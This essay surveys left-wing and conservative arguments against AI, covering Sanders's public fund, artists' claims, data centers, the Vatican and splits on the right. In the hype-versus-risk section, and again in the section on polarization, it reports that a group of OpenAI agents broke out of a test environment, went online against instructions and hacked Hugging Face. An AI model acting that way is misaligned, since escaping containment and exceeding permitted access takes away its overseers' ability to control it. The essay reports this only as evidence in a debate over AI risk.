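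That payment would cost about $350 billion a year. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and that Sanders acknowledged many AI firms make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total.

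In *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) objects from the right that Sanders's plan for public stakes in AI companies would give the government major control over them and a reason never to let them fail. The bill bans bailouts, but a later Congress could lift the ban. The Trotskyist World Socialist Web Site makes a similar complaint from the far left in *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026), calling the plan a state bailout of AI monopolies. President Trump has also floated public stakes in AI companies. Both he and Sanders expect the industry to survive and want the public to own a share of it.

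American unions ask for less than Sanders does. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, says technology can develop in a way that "makes work better and safer" if workers have a say in research, deployment and collective bargaining. Hollywood's writers won terms of this kind after their 2023 strike, which let them use AI if the studio agrees but don't let the studio require it. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that weak federal oversight is pushing unions to negotiate safeguards in their contracts.

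### Artists' work

AI companies trained their models on books, pictures and articles without asking or paying most of the people who made them, and the models now compete with those people. Critics conclude that the companies owe artists payment and a say in whether their work is used.

AI does compete with human workers, at least at the cheaper end of the market. In Bateman and Merchant's podcast, Merchant said that illustrators and copywriters report the steepest losses in work the public never sees, such as pictures for a company's internal presentations, where an image 60 or 70 percent as good will do. He admits that the workers who send in their stories are partly self-selecting.

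The AI companies' best reply is that learning from a work is different from copying it. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. The fair use ruling is a better answer to the legal complaint than to the moral one, because writers can still lose their livelihoods to AI that was trained lawfully.

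Sanders extends the artists' argument to everyone. Broadband Breakfast reports that he told a press conference that every tweet, email and article people write is part of AI, so the public should share in the wealth. This is a good argument for a public fund, but it does little for artists' specific claims, because an illustrator who lost a career would receive the same $1,000 as someone who had only written emails.

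The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow opposes giving artists a new copyright over AI training. A few companies control most publishing, music and film, and he expects they would make artists sign the new right over to them. Instead, he wants creative workers to have stronger collective bargaining rights.

### Electricity and water

In the Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders argues that data centers drive up electricity bills, divert scarce water and prolong the use of fossil fuels. He cites a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. The state has fewer than two million households.

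The software engineer Sean Goedecke, a self-described left-winger, replies in *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments* that AI's environmental impact is real but often wildly overstated. Both can be right, because data centers use a lot of electricity even though a single use of AI takes little. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, 100 requests a day for a year would use about 9 kilowatt-hours, less than a thousandth of what an average American home uses in a year. AI agents that work on a task for hours use far more, and AI's total electricity use keeps growing.

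The climate argument against data centers is nearly the reverse of Smith's picture. It relies on climate science, and the people who make it generally want more wind and solar power. A data center that ran on new clean power and recycled its cooling water would meet most of the objection. Some critics on the left also think that the subject gets too much attention. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, worry that it obscures the power that AI companies are accumulating. (This Sanders is Nathan, a data scientist.)

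### Surveillance and sorting

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American that the real threat from AI is the harm it already does, including wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, built a theory on harms like these in *Resisting AI* (2022). He argues that AI tends to carry old inequalities forward because it predicts the future from records of the past. Governments that want to cut spending find it attractive, he says, because it can sort large numbers of people into those who get help and those who don't. The officials who use it stop thinking about what they are doing, which McQuillan calls "thoughtlessness" in *Non fascist AI*, a term the philosopher Hannah Arendt applied to the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. McQuillan does not think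 all AI is fascist, but he considers it highly suitable for fascist aims. He doubts that regulation can fix this and wants councils of workers and citizens to resist AI.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal comes close to what McQuillan fears. The tax authority used a risk model that treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of possible fraud. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and demanded money back, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. But Dutch law also made parents repay the full benefit for small mistakes, and officials enforced that rule without an algorithm, so removing the model would have prevented only part of the injustice.

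Reviewers have found McQuillan's diagnosis of the problem more convincing than its details or his proposed solutions. Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) concluded that his book, *Resisting AI*, lacks the technical analysis to support its claims about society. A review of the book in *Information & Culture* calls the recent record of popular assemblies "tragically meager" and notes that cooperative platforms have struggled against venture-backed rivals.

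### The new Luddites

Nichols, an editor of the left-wing magazine The Nation, reports in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance* that after critics called Senator Sanders a Luddite, he replied, "I am not a Luddite". Nichols himself sees nothing shameful in the label. He quotes Doctorow's view that the Luddites imagined whom a technology could be used for and against.

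Doctorow applies this to AI by distinguishing "centaurs" from "reverse centaurs". A centaur is a person who gets help from a machine, such as a radiologist who uses AI for a second opinion. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine, such as a radiologist who must approve its results at high speed and take the blame for its mistakes. Both radiologists could be using the same software, and the difference is who decides how they use it.

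Merchant describes how a company can give its translation work to AI and ask its translators to check the output. Managers then say that checking takes less skill than translating, and cut the translators' pay. Even where AI replaces nobody, managers can bring it up when workers ask for a raise or try to organize a union. Merchant therefore thinks that what AI allows managers to do matters more than how powerful it is. He wants workers to have democratic control over how technology enters their workplace.

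Jon Bateman, who hosted the podcast, pointed out that consumers would gain from cheap translation. Merchant agreed that AI is welcome where it opens a new market, such as translating a menu for a tourist in Japan who would never have hired an interpreter. He had no general answer for cases where cheap AI competes with existing workers. This is a serious gap, because translators who controlled the technology might well vote to keep it out, and people who could never afford a translator would have no say. Bateman also asked whether the United States would fall behind China if it held back, a worry Merchant called more than 90 percent specious.

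Merchant's argument is about power, because it would give workers no reason to refuse AI that they had voted to bring in on their own terms. But he and Nichols both raise concerns that go beyond who owns the machines. Merchant asks what people want machines to do in a human society, and Nichols writes of a longing to stay human.

### Marketing or danger

The left is divided over whether to believe the AI companies' own warnings. In September 2026 Jacobin published opposite answers on consecutive days.

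The British socialist writer Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) that predictions of extinction serve as advertising, because a machine that could kill everyone sounds like it deserves enormous investment. Critics call this "criti-hype", a term that the technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it.

Seymour also objects to stories about an AI takeover on philosophical grounds. A researcher might find it useful to say that a language model has a goal, in the loose sense that a thermostat has one. Takeover stories treat this goal as a real cause inside the machine, one that can generate further goals such as avoiding shutdown and gathering resources. Seymour thinks this is a mistake because the model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life.

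But a system can be dangerous without an inner life. A chess program doesn't want anything in Seymour's sense, yet it can beat anyone who plays it. An AI agent, a program that runs a model repeatedly and gives it access to tools, could likewise keep taking steps toward a result nobody intended.

In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) accepts that AI companies exaggerate and that earlier predictions of doom have failed. But he argues that the risk is still real, like the wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. OpenAI had recently disclosed that a large group of its agents had broken out of a test environment, gone onto the internet against instructions and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Phillips adds that many people who warn about AI, including independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, have no AI to sell. Even Seymour accepts that the Anthropic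 researchers whose warnings set off the September argument were sincere.

The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence against Bender and Hanna's view, shared by Paris Marx (2026) in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, that a chatbot is a kind of elaborate autocomplete. These systems may work by predicting text, but that doesn't limit them to harmless tasks, though the break-in doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction. The skeptics have a stronger case about the companies' motives.

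Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, argues that Sanders repeats the industry's own story, whereas Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez concentrates on present harms such as fake sexual images and dependence on chatbots. Marx says bosses use AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted anyway. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* likewise argues that the real threat to jobs is a financial bubble. Both arguments contradict that of Sanders, who fears for jobs because he expects AI to work. Sanders and Marx still both want a pause in building data centers.

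In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix tries to move past the dispute over whether AI is hype. Calling something hype is a technical claim about whether it works, and Blix thinks that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems, because the political projects behind AI would remain. The journalist Garrison Lovely reaches a similar conclusion from the other side of the dispute. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he argues that AI does pose existential risks, and that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power.

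Neither camp is rejecting science. The skeptics think AI is a bad product with a myth attached, and the alarmed quote computer scientists.

### Has the left refused to engage?

In *The left is missing out on AI*, a February essay for Transformer, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that the left had persuaded itself to hate, mock and ignore AI. His main evidence is that The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1 had all described chatbots as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. Once writers treat that as settled, they have no reason to ask what AI might do next, and they leave the question to the right. He treats Sanders as a rare exception.

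One possible reply draws on Merchant, who says that most critics who call AI useless still take it seriously, if only because everyone else does and managers are already using it. Unions have also engaged with AI practically, and the AFL-CIO published its principles four months before the essay appeared. Sanders was not quite alone either, since Lovely had already written a Jacobin cover story on extinction risk, which he described in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*.

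These replies show that the left has not ignored AI, but they don't fully answer Kagan-Kans, whose main complaint was that left-wing intellectuals gave little thought to its future abilities. Some Marxists have noticed the same habit. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* describes "debunkers" who are annoyed by the whole conversation and regard AI as pure hype. Kagan-Kans was largely right about this in February, but by September Jacobin was printing both sides of the debate.

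### Are these conservative arguments?

Goedecke argues that many popular objections to AI are the kind conservatives have traditionally made, though he says they aren't necessarily right-wing in themselves.

His first example is copyright. Before 2023, leftists mostly opposed intellectual property, either because they opposed property or because it enriched media corporations, and now many of them defend it against AI companies. Those who now want stronger copyright are inconsistent. Those who sided with file-sharers against record labels and now side with illustrators against OpenAI are less clearly so, because they support the weaker party in both cases. Doctorow is consistent both in his view of copyright and in his support for the weaker party.

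Goedecke is most persuasive about art and the soul. Some critics say that AI art corrodes the human spirit, whatever its quality and whoever profits from it. Goedecke compares this with conservative arguments from intuition against abortion and homosexuality. No payment would satisfy someone who holds this view, so it resembles religious objections. But love of craft also has a long history on the left. William Morris, the Victorian designer and socialist, imagined a future in *News from Nowhere* (1890) in which people make things by hand for pleasure and leave the irksome work to much-improved machines.

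He also claims that the left used to champion strange new technological art while the right called it degenerate. This claim is weaker, because left-wing critics such as Theodor Adorno attacked commercial mass culture in the 1940s, and critics of AI images often complain that they are derivative, not that they are strange.

Goedecke recalls that Joe Biden suggested coal miners could learn to code, and asks why illustrators deserve more sympathy. That is a fair question for Democrats who were indifferent to the miners, but unions and many socialists did ask for pay and retraining for them, and people wanted to close the mines because burning coal damages the climate. Goedecke later conceded that AI, like all automation, is an anti-labor technology, so a left that focuses on labor will naturally oppose it. He also regards worries about jobs and the environment as classically left-wing.

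Where the left's case against AI is conservative, it need not be anti-modern. Salaried professions, union contracts and copyright are all part of modern society, so someone who wants to conserve them is defending part of it. Only the argument about the human spirit could easily grow into a wider rejection of modernity, and many of the people who make it don't object to antibiotics or trains.

### Machines for the public, or fewer machines

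Socialists have often been more enthusiastic about machines than their opponents have. Lenin defined communism in 1920 as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. In the early 1970s Salvador Allende's government in Chile built Cybersyn, a network of telex machines and a computer meant to help run nationalized factories. Sanders's plan to vote the public's shares in AI companies is a milder form of public control over technology.

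Other left-wing defenses of AI start with the people it helps. Blind people use AI apps to describe what is in front of them. Goedecke notes that the left usually sympathizes with chronically ill patients who distrust their doctors, and imagines the left arguing that these patients need AI to catch doctors' mistakes. In September 2024 the American writing charity NaNoWriMo said that condemning AI outright ignored issues of class and disability. Many writers were furious, including disabled writers who resented the suggestion that they needed AI to write. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to blind people who use AI to describe what they can't see. Welfare algorithms can also cut off disabled people's benefits, so neither side can claim to speak for disabled people as a group.

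Degrowth is the left-wing current that comes closest to rejecting modernity. Its supporters, such as the anthropologist Jason Hickel, want rich countries to plan cuts in their use of energy and materials, because they doubt that economies can keep growing without wrecking the climate. McQuillan draws on degrowth to propose "decomputing", which would reduce society's dependence on large-scale computing and favor tools that communities can control themselves. Clean electricity or public ownership would not satisfy someone who wants society to do less computing.

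But degrowth is selective. Hickel wants fewer private jets, advertisements and large cars, but more public transport, health care and renewable energy, which need industry and science. Degrowth rejects endless growth and much of the market, so it is only partly anti-modern. It also has fierce opponents on the left. Phillips, who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, wrote a 2015 book, *Austerity Ecology & the Collapse-Porn Addicts*, defending growth and industry against environmentalists who want less of both.

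## The conservative and religious case against AI

Conservatives share several of the left's complaints about AI, including those about jobs and electricity bills. But many base their objections on a belief about what a human being is. Christian conservatives hold that God made people in his own image, which gives each person a worth that no machine can have. Taxes and safety rules don't obviously resolve that kind of objection, so people who reject modernity are probably more common on the right than on the left.

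### Replacing or remaking human beings

Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist and now host of the *War Room* podcast, calls AI the central issue of our time. Jon Stokes, a Christian who co-founded an AI company, interviewed him for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026). Bannon argues that the Holy Spirit makes people like God and that technologists are now trying to do this themselves. He sees AI as part of transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits, and considers it blasphemous. He also thinks nobody can undo it after a certain point.

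Joe Allen, who covers transhumanism for *War Room*, made the case at greater length in *Dark Aeon* (2023). Allen, who studied religion at university, treats transhumanism as a rival faith whose followers are promised eternal life in digital form and await the "singularity", a transformation in which machine intelligence grows beyond human control.

Some people in the industry do talk this way. *In Defense of Our Country*, an essay on the localist website Front Porch Republic, quotes Elon Musk's remark that humanity increasingly appears to be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one. Stokes replies that many people who work in AI, himself included, don't like transhumanism. He doubts that superintelligence is coming and compares talk of summoning demons to boys telling ghost stories around a campfire.

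It is also hard to say where remaking human beings begins, since glasses and pacemakers already improve on nature. Rachel Bovard, a conservative activist whom Stokes also interviewed, accepts AI as a tool that helps people but not as a substitute for human knowledge, relationships or craft. She has called transhumanism a threat "from the pathetic boardrooms of hell", but in the same speech she told conservatives not to "cower in a Luddite crouch". She supports AI in health care and transportation. She objects to some technologists' ambition to remake human beings, but would keep most of the technology.

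Bannon and Allen are harder to classify. *War Room* gave a lot of airtime to opponents of Covid vaccines, so its audience heard AI and vaccines described as parts of one threat. Smith's argument predicts this combination, though surveys suggest that most opponents of AI don't share it.

### Children, marriage and the family

Children learn how to treat people by dealing with people who get tired, disagree and want something in return. A chatbot needs nothing from them, and its maker usually wants them to keep using it. Conservatives conclude that a child who spends hours with one may come to expect other people to serve them too. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from the Catholic Church's offices for doctrine and for education, similarly warns that children could come to treat relationships as transactions and teachers as dispensers of information. The same reasoning applies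 to marriage, because an AI companion that never needs care could make a husband or wife seem too demanding.

These products are reaching children. In a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once. That August, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation. Meta removed the passages. The episode is good evidence that companies can't be trusted to set these limits alone. It does less to show that chatbots damage children's relationships in general, which would take years of study.

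Technology can also help families. *The Tech–Trad Alliance* (Ehrett 2026) describes a talk in which the venture capitalist Katherine Boyle argued that it could let more parents work from home and make education cheaper. But a parent could accept both benefits and still keep a ten-year-old away from chatbots. Conservatives who want age limits on AI companions are asking for the kind of rule that modern societies already apply to alcohol.

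Catherine Bracy, a writer on the left, thinks the right has the more persuasive message on AI. In *The Critics are Right*, she argues that conservatives talk about people's children, relationships and sense of self, while the left responds with governance frameworks and economic theories.

### Work as more than a wage

Many conservatives fear losses that payments from Sanders's proposed public fund would not make up for. In its note, the Vatican describes work as a way for people to grow, form relationships and share responsibility for the world. If that is right, a society could harm people by leaving them with nothing to do, even if it paid them generously.

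The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that many conservative skeptics remember the factory closures from the 1980s through the 2000s and fear a repeat. It adds that their proposals on labor tend to be vague because the subject makes Republicans uncomfortable. The obvious remedies, such as stronger unions or limits on layoffs, are associated with the left.

Stokes says his own company no longer hires software developers below one of the most senior grades because AI tools do the junior work. He expects this to spread to other office work, and says nobody knows who will replace the senior people when they retire.

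Talk of "dignity" makes the argument less clear, though. The Vatican also holds that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or output, so someone who loses a job keeps their dignity. They may lose a chance to be useful and to develop their abilities, but people can also find that outside employment, for instance by raising children or looking after parents, which conservatives have long honored. The argument is therefore stronger against a future in which nobody needs anyone than against the loss of any particular job.

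### The rule of a hostile elite

Bannon fears "technofeudalism", in which a few technology companies rule over everyone else. Bovard adds that the people in charge don't share conservatives' values, and says she doesn't want the investor Peter Thiel to lead her coalition. Her worry is partly about how companies train chatbots. In a common method, people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. As Blaze Media points out, OpenAI's researchers wrote that this fits a model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the company's raters and researchers.

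Gregory Conti makes the political version of the argument in Compact. He believes Americans distrust AI because they sense that its widespread adoption is incompatible with a free society. Conti is therefore defending liberty, one of modernity's main achievements.

Conservatives disagree about who the hostile elite is. Bokhari (2026), in *For Progressives, Big Tech is Becoming the New Big Oil*, accuses ideological liberals of conspiring to take over AI safety. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, reports that Trump's allies blame effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. Suspicion of elites doesn't lead to a settled view of AI, because conservatives who fear the companies will tend to want regulation, while those who fear the people writing the regulations will tend to oppose it.

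Suspicion can also lead people to make weak arguments. Bannon, like critics on the left, warns that data centers will drain aquifers. Stokes answers that American data centers account for about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption, and suspects that both sides raise the issue mainly to weaken the billionaires. Data centers can still strain the water supply in a dry county, but if Stokes is right about the motive, both sides are mainly objecting to the owners.

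### Why Goldberg agreed with Walsh

In November 2025 Matt Walsh, a right-wing commentator at The Daily Wire, wrote that Americans were "sleepwalking into a dystopia". He predicted that AI would eliminate at least 25 million jobs within five to ten years, destroy every creative field, make it impossible to tell truth from fiction and leave children uneducated. The following month Michelle Goldberg, a progressive columnist at The New York Times, wrote that she disagreed with Walsh about nearly everything but shared exactly this view of AI.

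Goldberg could agree with Walsh because nothing on his list depends on being conservative. He did not mention God or traditional marriage. Goldberg also accepted that AI has good uses, especially in medicine. Their agreement is evidence for the fourth premise, that left and right share their reasons, but the reasons they share are fears about particular harms. Both want to protect mass literacy, a professional class of artists and a public that can agree on facts, all of which modern societies did much to create.

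### Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*

Paul Kingsnorth attacks modernity by name. He was an environmental campaigner in England who lost faith in mainstream environmentalism, moved to rural Ireland and joined the Romanian Orthodox Church in 2021. His book *Against the Machine* (2025) grew out of essays he had published online.

Kingsnorth uses "the Machine" to mean a system of power, money, ideas and technology that is replacing nature and inherited ways of life with things that people design and control. He considers AI only its latest product. He borrows partly from Ellul and partly from the American historian Lewis Mumford, who called the organized labor that built the pyramids a "megamachine" with human parts. He thinks the system grows out of an old desire to escape all limits and become gods. He even entertains the idea that AI is a way for some spiritual force to enter the world.

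Kingsnorth's history begins with Christendom, the medieval order in which western Europeans shared a religion that gave meaning to work, authority and death. He follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that modern people still use moral language after losing the beliefs that made sense of it. In his account, the Reformation, the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment broke up the Christian order, but people still needed something to worship and turned to money and the self. Meanwhile, English landowners enclosed common land, which pushed villagers into wage labor and cities, and European empires then did much the same to people elsewhere. He borrows the French philosopher Simone Weil's idea that uprooted people go on to uproot others.

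Kingsnorth sums up the change as the replacement of past, people, place and prayer with science, the self, sex and the screen. He thinks progressives have contributed by breaking down inherited customs and identities, and conservatives by defending markets that break down towns and families. He also rejects using Christianity as a weapon to save "the West", because he sees the modern West as the place where the Machine began.

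Kingsnorth recommends self-denial, in which each person decides which technologies to refuse and sticks to the decision, and he offers no political program. A "raw" ascetic gives up screens entirely and leaves modern society. A "cooked" ascetic stays but keeps to strict limits, perhaps by owning no smartphone and never using AI. Kingsnorth admires the Luddites as "reactionary radicals", people who fought to defend a local way of life against both employers and the state.

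No payment, safety rule or change of owner would satisfy him, and he sees science and individualism as part of what went wrong. He is fully anti-modern, although most of his advice is for people who will keep living among machines.

Critics complain that Kingsnorth's concept of the Machine is too vague. It covers the enclosure of a sixteenth-century field, the British Empire and a teenager's phone, so he could blame almost any event on it. Ellul, by contrast, named competition as the mechanism that spreads new techniques. The concept also gives little help in choosing between technologies. Kingsnorth could reply that he is describing what people have come to worship, and that a reader can ask whether a device strengthens or weakens their ties to past, people, place and prayer. That test is usable for a phone but seems much less useful for antibiotics.

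The history has gaps too. Medieval monks adopted waterwheels and mechanical clocks early and enthusiastically, so the love of efficiency predates the fall of Christendom. Before industry, nearly half of all children died before adulthood. Anyone who wants to go back even part of the way has to explain how people would avoid those deaths, and Kingsnorth is much better at describing what modern people have lost than what they would give up by going back.

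### Declining AI and keeping it out of town

Brad East, an American theologian, gives similar personal advice without rejecting modern society. In *You Don't Have to Use AI*, East (2026) argues for the "Bartleby Option", named after the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers requests with "I would prefer not to". He thinks people ask how they should use AI when they should first ask whether they are free not to use it.

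He mainly argues against the claim that AI is inevitable. If it is, he says, nothing anyone does will matter, so there is no point in urging people to adopt it. He recalls C. S. Lewis's complaint about communists who told him to support the revolution because it was bound to come, and argues that being unable to stop something doesn't make it good. He also defends people who criticize AI without having tried it, since nobody has to drive a car to see the exhaust. He thinks that if AI is as disruptive as its supporters say, people should adopt it more slowly.

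The argument against inevitability is sound, but a professor has more of the freedom East describes than a call center worker whose employer has installed AI. Refusing to use AI also does nothing about deepfakes or a neighbor's chatbot habit. East's view of modernity is almost the opposite of Kingsnorth's, since East asks society to respect an individual's choice, which is a modern principle.

The Front Porch Republic essay calls for whole communities to refuse AI. It bases its argument on "the holiness of the world" and objects to AI mostly because of what data centers would do to land, water and towns. One project planned in Utah would cover 20,000 acres and use up to nine gigawatts of electricity, more than twice what the state uses now. A physicist at Utah State University estimated that its heat could raise nighttime temperatures in the valley by as much as 28 degrees Fahrenheit.

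The essay opposes data centers partly because it supports popular self-rule, and it quotes the US Constitution and Thomas Jefferson. It also quotes Toni Morrison, James Baldwin and the Buddhist monk Thich Nhat Hanh, and attacks America's foreign wars, so calling it right-wing would be misleading. It blames the people who build, sell and use AI rather than the technology itself, arguing that a knife is never responsible for a crime. Marx also used the example of a knife to make nearly the same distinction.

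But the essay dismisses the possible benefits of AI too quickly. It mocks the hope that AI will cure diseases and calls medical breakthroughs "unprovable", although a sick reader might reasonably accept a data center in exchange for a treatment. Its contempt for labor-saving devices also brings it closer to Kingsnorth than its appeals to the Constitution suggest. The belief that modern people treat the earth as dead matter is a much wider complaint than a vote against a data center, which is ordinary democratic politics.

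### The Vatican's documents

The Catholic Church's recent teaching on AI is very different from its earlier condemnation of modernity. In the *Syllabus of Errors* (1864), Pope Pius IX rejected the idea that a pope should come to terms with "progress, liberalism and modern civilization".

In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, relationships and a desire for truth. It therefore considers AI a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it, although computer scientists usually call a machine intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it produces them. The Vatican warns that people who forget this distinction may start to value one another by the work they can do, which would endanger the unborn, the unconscious and the old.

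The Vatican's conclusion about human worth doesn't depend on its claims about what AI cannot do. If people have dignity because God made them, they keep it even if a machine outperforms them at everything. A skeptic could still say that the Vatican defines intelligence so that no machine can have it, and some of its claims about AI's limits may look weaker as the technology improves.

The note is favorable to science, saying that technology has "remedied countless evils" and that AI has great potential in diagnosing illness, farming and forecasting extreme weather. It opposes what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve every problem and that efficiency matters more than people. It also warns against idolatry. A passage reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) insists that AI is a creation of human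 hands and must never receive "undue worth".

American conservatives will like the Vatican note's concern for unborn children, and the left will like its criticism of inequality, carbon emissions and the power of a few large companies. The Vatican bases all these concerns on human dignity, so the note fits neither American party well.

Pope Leo XIV went further by devoting an encyclical, a more authoritative kind of document, to AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) concerns "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. Leo signed it on May 15, 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to industrial capitalism. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he also upheld workers' right to organize and to earn a living wage. He wanted to make industrial society just and did not call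 for its end. By choosing the anniversary, Leo XIV placed his response to AI in the same tradition.

According to The American Conservative, religious and populist skeptics in the United States welcomed the encyclical's warnings about AI and technology more generally. Some of them may want more than the Church does.

### The split on the right

In September 2025, President Trump had dinner with the heads of the largest technology companies, who thanked him for supporting their industry. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* contrasts the dinner with a speech Hawley gave down the street a few hours earlier, in which he attacked Silicon Valley's "transhumanist" ideal and said America was founded on the worth of the common man.

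The American Conservative divides the right into three camps.

| Camp | Prominent members | View of AI | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Hawley, Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah | Rapid development threatens workers, families and towns | Limits on children's access to chatbots and on data centers |
| Techno-optimists, or the tech right | The investors David Sacks and Marc Andreessen | AI will cure diseases and make the country rich, and America must beat China | Few rules, and a ban on state AI laws |
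| The middle | Most elected Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz of Texas | Good for business, with some side effects | Make data centers pay for their own power |

The tech right is the smallest camp but has the most influence over the administration. Trump removed restrictions on AI development in January 2025. That July he announced an AI Action Plan and three executive orders. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, these cleared the way for data centers, promoted exports of American AI and tried to prevent "woke AI".

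The skeptics have had less success. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* reports that more than 60 of Trump's allies urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models before release. His administration was preparing a much milder, voluntary arrangement for showing new models to the government first. Trump canceled even that on May 21, 2026, saying he didn't want to dull America's edge.

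In September an Anthropic employee resigned over fears that the company's work could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Bannon was sharing a platform with Sanders by then, but Nicastro reports that Trump dismissed the risk as a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

Ehrett thinks the alliance between technology investors and social conservatives was bound to collapse because they disagree about what a person is. The investors look for limits to overcome, while the conservatives think living within limits is part of being human. "Bound to" may be too strong. According to City Journal, libertarians and religious traditionalists disagreed almost as deeply in the early 1960s, but a common enemy, communism, held them together. China, which the tech right constantly mentions, could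 be that common enemy now.

Few of the skeptics want less technology overall. *The Right Needs AI Realism* argues that "America should build". The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?* calls for a vision of technology that is "postliberal but not premodern", with more attention to physical invention and less to the internet. Germany's reactionary modernists set a precedent for wanting advanced machines without a liberal society, though a Christian idea of human dignity would rule out much of what they stood for.

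### Polarization and sound criticism

Some conservatives now oppose criticism of AI because of who the critics are. The commentator Ben Shapiro has presented resistance to AI and data centers as proof that "the Left hates innovation". Deseret News (2026) replied that wariness of revolutions is a conservative instinct, and asked when embracing new technology had become conservative.

Day describes feeling this pressure himself. He admits that he agrees about AI with Ezra Klein, a liberal New York Times columnist whom he usually attacks, and half-jokes that Klein's support for an idea usually means it will end badly. But he thinks Klein is right that the physical world now depends on software and that AI agents operating in that software don't behave reliably. As evidence, Day cites the Hugging Face break-in, which a conservative can check without trusting Klein. Yet he sees a consensus forming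 on the right that such worries are foolish or sinister. His own magazine's executive director disagrees with him.

Day's explanation fits the polls, in which Republicans warmed to AI again in October after Trump had attacked its critics. It also suggests that agreement like Goldberg's with Walsh is fragile, because a cue from a party can make a shared worry look like the other side's position. Bokhari's article on liberal elites and AI safety appeared in The American Conservative one week after Day's. Arguments about children, work and the soul may last longer, since conservatives made them before Klein took up the subject and can keep making them without agreeing with him.

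## Joint campaigns by left and right

Goldberg and Walsh could share a view of AI without acting on it together. A joint campaign is a harder test because the partners have to write down what they want, but they may still want it for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for reasons that the others reject. The strong claim is true only if left and right agree on the reasons as well as the rule.

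### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz took up the ban and tied it to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and 40 attorneys general from both parties asked for its removal. Steve Bannon also campaigned against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly accepted a five-year version, then proposed deleting the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

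The vote count makes the agreement look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted for deletion once he had lost. That autumn, Republican leaders tried to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in December after members of both parties objected. Trump then directed the Justice Department by executive order to challenge state AI laws in court.

The winners agreed that states should make the rules, but they didn't have to agree on the rules themselves or want less technology. California wanted AI companies to publish their safety plans, Tennessee had protected musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and many Republican governors were defending states' right to govern themselves.

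### What the two statements affirm

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organized two statements signed by prominent people on both the left and right. In October 2025 it published a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Bannon among the signatories, along with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Hinton, one of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Others included conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security advisor Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

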